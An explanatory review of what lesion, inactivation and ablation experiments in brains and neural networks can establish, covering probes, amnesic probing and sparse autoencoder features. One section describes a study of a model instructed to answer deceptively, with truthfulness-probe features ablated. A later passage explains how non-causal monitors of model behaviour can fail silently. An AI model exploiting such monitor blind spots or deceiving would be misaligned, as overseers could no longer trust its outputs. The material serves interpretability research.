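# Correlational and Causal Evidence for Internal Mechanisms: What Inactivation and Ablation Experiments Can Establish

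## What is the difference between observing a component and intervening on it?

In an inactivation or ablation experiment, researchers silence or remove one part of a working system and measure how the system's behaviour changes. Neuroscientists have removed brain tissue from animals to do this since the work of Jean Pierre Flourens in the 1820s, and machine-learning researchers now run the same kind of test on artificial neural networks, including language models. A component is any part that a researcher can record or remove, such as a brain area, a single neuron or a layer of a network. A lesion permanently destroys brain tissue, inactivation silences it temporarily, and ablation replaces a network component's output with a value that lacks its usual information. All three can be called removal experiments.

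According to Bell and Bultitude's *Methods matter* (2018), researchers normally start by finding brain activity that changes predictably with behaviour, then interfere with that part of the brain to see whether the behaviour suffers. The recordings provide correlational evidence, while the interference provides causal evidence.

### Recording and decoding

A model variable is a quantity in a proposed account of how a system works. In one much-studied task, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots, decides whether they drift left or right overall, and reports its answer with an eye movement. The drift-diffusion model describes this decision as adding up noisy evidence from each moment of motion until the total reaches a bound, at which point the animal decides. Strong motion pushes the total quickly toward the correct bound. When motion is weak, noise matters more, so the total takes longer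 to reach a bound and sometimes reaches the wrong one. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* traces the mathematics to the physics of a particle diffusing between absorbing boundaries. The model variable here is the running total, called accumulated evidence. It is a term in an equation that predicts choices and reaction times, so it can be defined without measuring anything in the brain.

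Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, looked for the model's total in the brain. They recorded up to 203 neurons at once in monkeys' lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex, and computed a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates at each moment. On single trials, this sum fluctuated much as the model's total should. Its variance across trials grew with time, and later values predicted the monkey's choice better than earlier ones. The team also trained decoders, statistical rules that take the neurons' spike counts in 50-millisecond windows and output "left" or "right". A decoder trained on activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began worked nearly as well at other moments as decoders trained separately for each moment. The equivalent tool for a neural network is a probe, a small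 classifier trained to read a variable from the network's activations (the numbers its components produce while it runs).

These experiments are observational because the experimenters varied what the monkeys saw without manipulating LIP itself. The results establish that a decoder with the right weights can recover accumulated evidence from LIP activity, and they make LIP a good candidate for where the decision forms. They don't establish that the monkey's choice depends on those neurons, which would require knowing how the choice would change if their activity were different.

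### What it means to set a value

Observing Z = z means selecting the occasions when a component's activity Z happened to equal z. Intervening means forcing Z to equal z, whatever it would otherwise have been. Statisticians write this intervention as do(Z = z).

The notation belongs to structural causal models, which list a system's variables and give, for each one, a function that computes it from its direct causes, or parents. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps determine. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the intervention do(Z = z) as replacing the function for Z with the constant z and leaving every other function unchanged. Z no longer depends on its parents, so the arrows into it disappear. The arrows out of it stay, and the variables Z normally influences now respond to the new value. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*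 (2026) contains a formal proof that replacing functions in this way deletes exactly the arrows into the variables intervened on.

Cutting the incoming arrows matters because a shared cause can make two things move together. Suppose a stimulus u is either 0 or 1, and both Z and the behaviour Y copy it. Z then predicts Y perfectly, but on a trial with u = 1, do(Z = 0) leaves Y at 1 because Y doesn't depend on Z. If instead u drives Z and Z drives Y, again by copying, do(Z = 0) changes Y to 0. No amount of recording could distinguish these two systems, because their recordings are identical. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the distribution of the data alone does not determine an intervention's effect, which depends on the causal model that generated the data.

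There is an exception. If a researcher can measure all the parents of Z, the effect of the intervention follows from passive recordings:

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(z)) = \sum_{pa} p(y \mid z, pa)\, p(pa)$$

We can estimate the effect of intervening on Z from observations by comparing cases that share the same parent values (pa) but differ in Z, then averaging over the parent values. This only works if Z varies while its parents stay fixed. In the example above it never does, because u determines Z completely. An ordinary neural network has the same problem, because its input determines every activation. Activity in a brain area varies a lot, but nobody records all of the area's inputs.

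### Ways of silencing part of a brain

Methods for silencing brain activity only approximate do(Z = z). They push activity toward zero, but the experimenter can't fully control how much tissue they affect or for how long.

Lesions are the oldest method. A surgeon can cut or suck out tissue, which reliably removes large areas but also severs nerve fibres that pass through them. Injecting a toxin such as ibotenic acid kills neurons by overexciting them but spares those fibres. Bell and Bultitude note that animals need a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing, and the brain can reorganise in that time.

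The drug muscimol quiets neurons around the injection site by activating receptors for GABA, an inhibitory transmitter. It typically spreads less than 2 millimetres, takes 10 to 20 minutes to work fully, and wears off after a few hours. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* reports that about two microlitres abolished detectable spiking at every contact of the recording probe, and that the tissue stayed silent through sessions of 2.5 to 3.5 hours.

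To cool the cortex, researchers implant a small loop against its surface and pump chilled fluid through it, which silences the tissue within minutes. Evoked activity disappears below 20°C and returns to normal above 24°C, according to *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance*, and tissue warms by 10 to 20°C with each millimetre of distance from the loop. A half-millimetre gap between the loop and the cortex can therefore change how much cortex falls silent. *Acute Inactivation of Primary Auditory Cortex Causes a Sound Localisation Deficit* mapped temperatures in ferrets and found that cortex more than 500 micrometres outside the loop never got cold enough to stop firing.

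Optogenetics is a far faster way to silence neurons. Researchers use viruses or breeding to give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein. Light then either silences excitatory neurons directly or switches on inhibitory neurons that silence their neighbours. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) used inhibitory neurons in mice and detected silencing about 4 milliseconds after the light came on. It peaked at about 18 milliseconds. The silenced region was about a millimetre across or more, wider than the lit region, because quiet neurons stop exciting the ones around them. When the light went off, activity rose above its normal level for hundreds of milliseconds.

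Chemogenetics uses a drug in place of light. A virus inserts engineered receptors (DREADDs) into chosen neurons, and a drug designed for those receptors reduces the neurons' activity. Puchik and Kagan (2025), in *Probing the staying power of chemogenetics*, explain that the method can target one cell type, or even one connection between two areas, and that in macaques the receptors remain stable for about a year and a half. It gives less control over timing than light does. In one monkey study, *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, the researchers assumed the neurons were silenced from 15 to 120 minutes after the dose. Spatial resolution is also fairly low, as *Genetic Approaches for Neural Circuits Dissection in Non-human Primates* notes, although the method suits large populations of cells.

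All of these methods involve a trade-off, which Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) describe in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex. A stronger or wider manipulation is more likely to silence the whole target, but also more likely to silence neighbouring areas. An experiment understates the target's role if it silences only part of the target, and overstates that role if it also silences neighbouring areas.

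Neural networks remove this difficulty. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal model completely, down to each parameter, and can read every variable at once. They can also set any activation to an exact number and rerun the same input as often as they like. No brain experiment allows anything close to this. However, a network has an enormous number of parameters, and apart from the inputs and outputs, its variables have no obvious meaning.

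### The transformer, and three ways to ablate part of it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It passes through a series of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy and combine information across positions. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector at a position is a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essentially this form:

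$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here h₀ represents the token itself, a_l and m_l are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, and L is the number of layers. To predict the next token, the model normalises the final vector. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, this means dividing the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and rescaling each entry by a learned factor. A final matrix turns the result into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the model converts these into probabilities. Removing one component changes σ, which changes the scale of every other component's contribution.

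Ablating a component means overwriting its output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input drawn at random. The choice of replacement can change the result. Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the researcher usually picks the other input deliberately, so that it differs from the original in one respect.

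### Total, direct and indirect effects

Changing a component also changes the components after it, so an ablation has more than one kind of effect. The total effect is the change in output when all downstream components can change in response. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher holds all other components at their original values. The indirect effect is the change in output when the component keeps its original value but the others take the values the ablation would have given them.

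For example, suppose a network has two components, A and B, and an input u = 1. Let A = u, B = u + 2A, and the output Y = 3A + B.

| Run | A | B | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 3 | 6 | |
| Total effect: set A to 0, let B respond | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Direct effect: set A to 0, hold B at 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Indirect effect: keep A at 1, set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

If only the rule for B changes, to B = 4u − 3A, the intact network has B = 1 and Y = 4. Setting A to 0 raises B to 4 and leaves Y at 4. The direct effect is still −3, but an indirect effect of +3 cancels it, so the total effect is zero.

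Direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because Y is a sum. If Y were A × B, with the original rule for B, the total effect would be −3, the direct effect −3 and the indirect effect −2. The residual stream is also a sum, so contributions to a transformer's logits add up as long as σ stays fixed. With σ frozen, McGrath and colleagues compute a layer's direct effect by passing the difference between its ablated and original outputs through the final rescaling and matrix. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts and found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The effect of ablating very late layers was almost entirely direct, because little computation follows them.

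Inactivating a brain area yields a total effect. Nobody can hold the rest of the brain at the values it would have had.

### Necessary and sufficient

By the usual definitions, which Barez and colleagues give, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test whether a circuit (a set of connected components inside a network) is sufficient by replacing all activations outside it with activations from an input that lacks the relevant information. Small circuits rarely pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

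Neuroscientists use "sufficient" more loosely. They stimulate an area and look for a change in behaviour, with the rest of the brain intact and working. Slonina and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of one auditory area, but not of a neighbouring one, biased a monkey's judgements about sounds. This is evidence that activity in that area can influence a decision, but it does not show that the area could produce the decision alone.

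An area can also be sufficient in this sense without being necessary. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that memory retrieval does not need it, and from that evidence alone they might never have discovered that activating it is enough to cause retrieval. A finding that an area is dispensable applies only under specific conditions.

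The effect of an intervention depends partly on the task. Animals without a working auditory cortex do badly when they have to approach the source of a sound, yet Slonina and colleagues report that the animals' errors still fall on the correct side. The state of the rest of the system also matters. In one study, the localisation deficit often attributed to primary auditory cortex appeared in full only when researchers also inactivated a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. The kind of intervention matters too. On simple discriminations, severe deficits appear during reversible silencing that probably covers the whole auditory cortex, or for a limited period after a lesion, before performance gradually recovers. For a language model, the corresponding conditions are the prompts, the state of the other components, and the value that replaces the missing output.

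## Why is a signal that tracks a variable not proof that the system uses it?

A shared cause, as in the earlier example, can also occur inside a single network. Suppose two components copy the input x, so that h1 = x and h2 = x, and the output copies only h1. A probe trained on h2 predicts the output perfectly, but setting h2 to zero does not change the output, while setting h1 to zero makes the output zero.

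Recordings can't distinguish h1 from h2, and they also don't limit how much h2 could matter. Suppose the rule were output = h1 + c(h2 − h1), for some fixed number c. Since h1 and h2 are equal on every input, the second term is always zero and this network gives the same outputs as the first one. But when x = 1, setting h2 to zero changes the output by −c, which could be any number. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models. Ordinary prompts only show how the output responds to the ways activations vary across prompts. If an intervention pushes activations in a direction outside that variation, no statistic computed from the recordings can determine the size or sign of its first-order effect.

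A system can also use a signal that doesn't track any variable. If output = h1 × h3 and h3 is always 1, then h3 predicts nothing because it never varies, but setting it to zero makes the output zero.

Real systems can produce signals like h2 in several ways:

- The signal and the behaviour may share a cause, as h2 and the output do.
- One part of the system may make the decision and send a copy elsewhere, for instance to prepare a movement.
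- The decision may feed back onto the components that supplied the evidence, so that their activity partly reflects the outcome.
- The signal and the variable may both drift slowly, and slow drifts often line up by chance.
- The decoder may do the work itself, by computing or memorising something that the system never computes.

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas while mice turned a wheel to report where a visual stimulus had appeared. Activity in almost all of these areas correlated with the coming movement. The movement is unlikely to depend on all of them, and the correlations don't show which ones it does depend on.

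### Choice signals and feedback

When a monkey sees the same ambiguous stimulus many times, its answers vary from trial to trial, and so does the firing of its sensory neurons. Choice probability measures how closely the two are related. It is the chance that a neuron fired more on a trial that ended in its preferred choice than on one that ended in the other choice, so 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Britten and colleagues first described it in MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to motion (Urai and Murphy, 2016, *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*).

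An area can have a causal role in a decision while some or most of its correlation with choice comes from elsewhere. The obvious explanation for the correlation is that noise in the neurons influences the decision. If neurons that prefer rightward motion happen to fire more, the monkey becomes more likely to answer "right". This was a reasonable view of MT because, as Macke and Nienborg (2019) point out in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, the same laboratory had already biased monkeys' choices by electrically stimulating MT neurons.

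General alertness is an unlikely source of the correlations, because it would raise the firing of neurons that favour either answer, and the correlations would cancel out across a balanced population. Feedback is a more likely source. Once the monkey leans toward an answer, a signal from the decision circuit could boost the neurons that favour that answer. This would produce the same correlation, but the developing choice would be influencing the neurons instead of the neurons influencing the choice.

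To test for feedback, Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, recorded 76 neurons in V2, an early visual area, while two macaques judged whether a pattern of dots looked near or far. The pattern's depth changed at random on every video frame for two seconds. By averaging the frames that preceded each answer, the researchers found that later frames influenced the monkeys' choices progressively less. Choice probability, however, levelled off after about 500 milliseconds and did not decline. If it came only from neural noise feeding into the decision, it should have fallen over the trial, because late noise, like late frames, would have had less influence on the choice.

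Two other results also counted against the purely causal account. When the monkeys were offered a larger reward, they made more use of the stimulus, which should have raised choice probability on that account, but choice probability fell. The neurons also responded about 16% more strongly on trials that ended in their preferred choice, a larger change than the causal account could explain but similar to the effect of attention.

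These results rule out the view that choice probability reflects only a neuron's effect on the choice, but they don't establish how much of it is feedback. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* cites work on a similar task that attributes nearly all of choice probability to feedback. However, its own analysis found no appreciable contribution from the animals' earlier choices, which should have had a visible effect if everything that influences the decision also feeds back to sensory neurons. In one monkey, *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports choice signals in V2 that began early and stayed roughly constant, which fits an early contribution to the decision, whereas the timing in neighbouring V1 strongly suggested feedback. A mixture seems most likely, with the signal more a cause of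 the choice early in the trial and more a consequence later.

Even when neurons do affect a choice, their activity can correlate with it in the opposite direction from their effect. Macke and Nienborg describe an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction they were heading in. Some neurons in MST, another motion area, fired less before choices that matched their preferred direction. Electrical stimulation nevertheless pushed choices toward that direction, the opposite of what one would expect from the correlation. Strong choice signals are also common in sensorimotor areas such as the parietal cortex, where interfering with the neurons has frequently had little or no effect.

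### Slow drift and related variables

Feedback at least produces a real relationship between activity and choice. Sometimes the relationship is a statistical accident.

An action value is an animal's running estimate of the reward it can expect from an action. In a standard learning model, the animal updates the value of whichever action i it has just chosen:

$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,(R(t) - Q_i(t))$$

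Here R(t) is the reward on trial t and α sets the speed of learning. The value of the other action stays the same. Several groups had reported that roughly 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, track one of these values. They typically regressed each neuron's spike count on the two action values and classed it as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient was significant.

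Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this method to neurons that could not represent action values. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly from trial to trial, then paired them with action values from a separate simulation of an animal learning over four blocks of trials, each with its own reward probabilities. The method classed 42% of the random neurons as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It identified the same share of neurons simulated to encode action values. In recordings from unrelated experiments, it classed as action-value neurons 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

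False positives arise because the significance test treats every trial as independent. Action values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates also drift slowly, so neighbouring trials mostly repeat the same information. A few hundred trials may contain far fewer independent comparisons, so large coefficients turn up by chance much more often than the test allows for. Collecting more trials doesn't help. When the researchers doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall.

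To fix this, they compared each neuron with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that tracks the animal's action values should match its own session better than sessions from other days. This test reduced the rate at which random neurons were misclassified to chance, but it was less sensitive, detecting 29% of the genuine simulated action-value neurons. On earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, it reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

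To show a problem besides drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that never computes action values and instead adjusts its probability of choosing each action. The standard method classed 38% of the neurons encoding that probability as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action correlates with both action values, but in noisy data often only one correlation reaches significance. The neuron then appears to represent that value alone.

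Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. In one test, they generated artificial spike data that kept each neuron's slow fluctuations but scrambled their timing, then checked whether the real data correlated with action values more strongly than the artificial data did. More neurons passed than chance would predict in every rat brain area they tested except one part of the striatum. Fewer neurons passed a test that compared sessions, though the number was still above chance in several areas, including the striatum. They argued that this comparison may be too strict for their experiments, because different sessions used similar blocks and so produced similar action values.

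The reply makes a good case that action-value signals exist, mixed with signals for other decision variables. Researchers still use comparisons between sessions. For example, *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* randomly reassigns sessions 1,000 times to decide whether neural activity encodes a behavioural variable. But the dispute was about whether the correlation is real, and neither analysis tested whether the animals' choices depend on these neurons.

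### When the decoder does the work

A probe on a neural network is itself a trained model, and a flexible probe can learn a task from almost any input that preserves enough information. High accuracy may therefore reflect the probe's capacity to learn rather than how the network represents that information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a meaningless control task alongside a real one. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always get tag 17. Because the tags were random, the probe could only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

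A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. So the neural network, the more flexible probe, was memorising heavily, and its accuracy on the real task was poor evidence about ELMo. Which layer looked best also depended on the measure. With a linear probe, the first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26).

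*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because they fix one tag per word, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best possible model for a control task just memorises the vocabulary, so a probe that does badly may only be bad at memorising.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to rule out specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the success labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model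 and 0.263 for another on AUROC, a score on which chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. This is decent evidence that the states contain information beyond their position, but a control task can't show that the model uses that information.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes to intervene on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe to read it from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

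Some properties that probes could easily read at the end of the network didn't matter for word prediction there. Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but removing this information left word prediction accuracy essentially unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six data points can't rule out a moderate relationship.

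The removals that did hurt performance are harder to interpret, because the method deletes so much. Removing grammatical dependency labels deleted 738 directions from BERT's activation vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with more precise ones. Mean projection, for example, deletes one direction per label, from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. For dependency labels, it deletes 41 directions. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

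| Property removed | Original method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In two of the three cases, the original method did less damage than deleting random directions, so the large drops were not evidence that BERT used those properties in particular. Mean projection and LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, did more damage than their random controls in every case. BERT seems to rely on these grammatical properties, but much less than the first results suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary experiments.

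### Ablating units and features chosen by their activity

Researchers can also look for individual units whose activity matches a category, without using a probe. In image-recognition networks, some units respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest, and linear probes rank these selective units as the most important. *Much Easier Said Than Done* tests that ranking by ablating groups of units in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Removing highly selective units reduced performance only slightly, and in some cases not at all. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the losses better than selectivity alone, presumably because ablating a rarely active unit removes little.

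Much of this work in language models now uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token, and ablating it means subtracting its contribution. Researchers generally find interesting features by looking at when they are active. Several studies from 2026 removed features chosen this way, with mixed results.

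In the clearest success, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a simple rule: they picked features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. They tested four tasks, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, with three types of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B. They compared each ablation with 20 control ablations of other features, matched for number, frequency and strength. Removing the chosen features did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the controls left it at 93.6% on average. In the weakest result, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the chosen features and 98.3% after the control ablations.

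Deleting a sparse autoencoder feature that fires on a single token usually lowers the model's logit for that token, as one would expect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer they tested. The result depended on how the autoencoder had been trained. For the same model, features from one family of autoencoders mattered, while features from another were largely redundant.

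In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched six language models for features that detect grammatical errors. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word and chose the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentence. Removing these features usually made ungrammatical sentences more probable than removing random features did, but it also tended to change the probability of grammatical sentences, often by a similar amount. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena passed all of their tests for a specific effect, and only in GPT-2, the smallest model. The features influenced the models, but they generally did not act as the error detectors their activity had suggested.

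*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked its features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading than the shared features did.

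However, the shared features pushed the model toward answering "true" regardless of the facts, rather than making it honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy did not improve.

Rankings based on correlation can also put features in the wrong order. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose this example after the fact, but their wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, they tested predictions of whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes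 in each activation, were right 91 to 97% of the time, compared with 17 to 35% for linear probes. Such a probe can fail if it reads only the last token, because it then predicts no change from removing a feature that fires earlier in the prompt.

In every one of these studies that included random controls, the features chosen by activity had a larger effect than random ones. This is sometimes an easy test to pass, because only a few features are active on any given token and a random set may therefore contain almost nothing to remove. Tiwari and colleagues matched their random sets only by number of features, so part of the gap between 6% and 1% could reflect how active the features were. Hoang and colleagues also matched activity, which makes their positive result more convincing.

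### What correlational evidence is good for

Correlations are a good way to decide where to start, because testing every component by intervention is slow, especially in a brain. In the truthfulness study, the probe's top 16 features included 2 of the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, compared with 0.02 expected by chance. A set chosen by how active each feature was, as well as by its alignment with the probe, flipped 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. Macke and Nienborg report that after recordings in mice showed traces of previous choices in the posterior parietal cortex, researchers silenced the area with light and found that those choices biased the mice less.

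Correlations can also establish that information is present, if the analysis rules out drift, memorisation and obvious shortcuts. A component can't use information it doesn't have, so Elazar and colleagues begin their method with probing. If a probe does no better than chance, there is nothing to remove. A failed linear probe isn't conclusive, though, because the information could be there in a form that only a more complex probe could detect.

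A signal can be useful for monitoring without being a cause. A barometer helps predict storms without producing them, and in the toy network h2 is a perfect monitor of the output. Tiwari and colleagues describe many of the features in their truthfulness probe as diagnostic readouts, which may be useful for detecting a behaviour even though removing them rarely changes it. A monitor's value depends on how often it is right under the conditions in which people will use it.

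Those conditions can change, and a non-causal indicator may then fail without warning. If something alters h1 but not h2, the output changes but the monitor's reading stays the same. Probes can also reach high accuracy by relying on the format of a task, and those probes fail when the format changes. A monitor therefore needs testing on inputs where the likely shortcuts no longer work. Even if it detects a problem, changing the signal it reads may not fix the behaviour, just as resetting h2 does not change the output.

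## What does a loss of performance after silencing or ablation show?

If performance falls when researchers remove a component, the removal affected performance on that task under those conditions. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the component carries out a particular function. Physicians drew conclusions of this kind from damaged brains long before anyone could record from a neuron.

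### Inferring function from damage

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient who seemed to understand speech but could say little except "tan". Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found damage in the lower part of his left frontal lobe. Broca concluded from this and later cases that the region supports speech production.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison (H.M. in the literature) could still hold a conversation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he improved from day to day at tracing a star seen in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. The removed tissue therefore seemed to matter for one kind of memory and not for others.

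In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats and tested the rats in mazes. Their errors depended much more on how much cortex he had removed than on where it came from, and he inferred that no single place stores the memory of a maze. Critics argued that rats find their way by sight, touch and smell, so a bigger lesion may cause more errors by depriving them of more cues.

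Newsome and Paré (1988) designed a more specific test in *A selective impairment of motion perception*. After they injected ibotenic acid into MT, monkeys needed a much stronger motion signal to judge which way dots were moving. The monkeys could still detect faint contrast about as well as before, so blindness, inattention or trouble moving the eyes couldn't explain the result. The lesions therefore supported the same role for MT that recordings had suggested.

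A deficit after removal means that the total effect of the removal is not zero. It also counts against the idea that the component only holds a copy of a signal used elsewhere, since deleting a copy should change nothing. But the removal may have caused the deficit by disturbing other parts of the system. Even if it didn't, the component may serve a different step of the task than the researchers thought, or they may have described its function wrongly.

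### Skills that survive a lesion but not a drug

Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard found the first of these problems in rats trained to press a lever in a timed pattern. When the group injected muscimol into the part of motor cortex that helps control the paw, the rats could no longer do the task. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection, so he permanently destroyed that part of it with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, without having practised since.

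*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports the full experiments. The rats had to press twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. In five rats, muscimol sharply reduced the share of well-timed presses and disrupted the movements. But rats with motor cortex lesions, first tested 5 to 10 days after surgery, had kept the skill. The team estimated that the drug reached a far smaller volume than the lesions had destroyed, so its greater effect did not come from silencing more tissue. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even when the stimulation was too weak to move a resting rat.

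Motor cortex sends signals to many deeper structures. If those structures produce the learned movements, suddenly changing their input could disrupt the movements, which could recover once the structures had adjusted to the input's absence. Nobody had mapped the circuit for this skill in rats, so the team tested the explanation in zebra finches, whose song circuit is well known. A small area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song.

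Five finches with Nif destroyed on both sides started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were much the same as before. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs became variable and unstructured, like those of young birds or of adults without HVC. The drug probably had not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect.

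The researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording downstream in HVC. They analysed the four birds in which they had destroyed more than 80% of Nif on that side. HVC's activity outside singing dropped immediately, then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, and HVC's activity during song had changed greatly. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and by the third any remaining difference in HVC was no larger than the usual drift in such recordings. Larger lesions caused larger initial changes in HVC, which suggests that the changes came from losing Nif's input rather than from the electric current used to make the lesions.

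Such a recovery could happen if neurons became easier to excite. Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its total input reaches 1, and it normally gets 0.8 from the previous neuron in a chain and 0.3 from Nif. Without Nif the total is 0.8, so the neuron stays silent and the chain breaks. If the neuron's threshold then falls to 0.7, it fires again without input from Nif. Neurons are known to adjust their excitability in this way, which is called homeostatic regulation. Otchy and colleagues simulated a whole chain of such neurons and predicted that songs would slow down and break off early right after the lesion, then recover. The birds' songs followed this pattern, but other mechanisms could also produce it.

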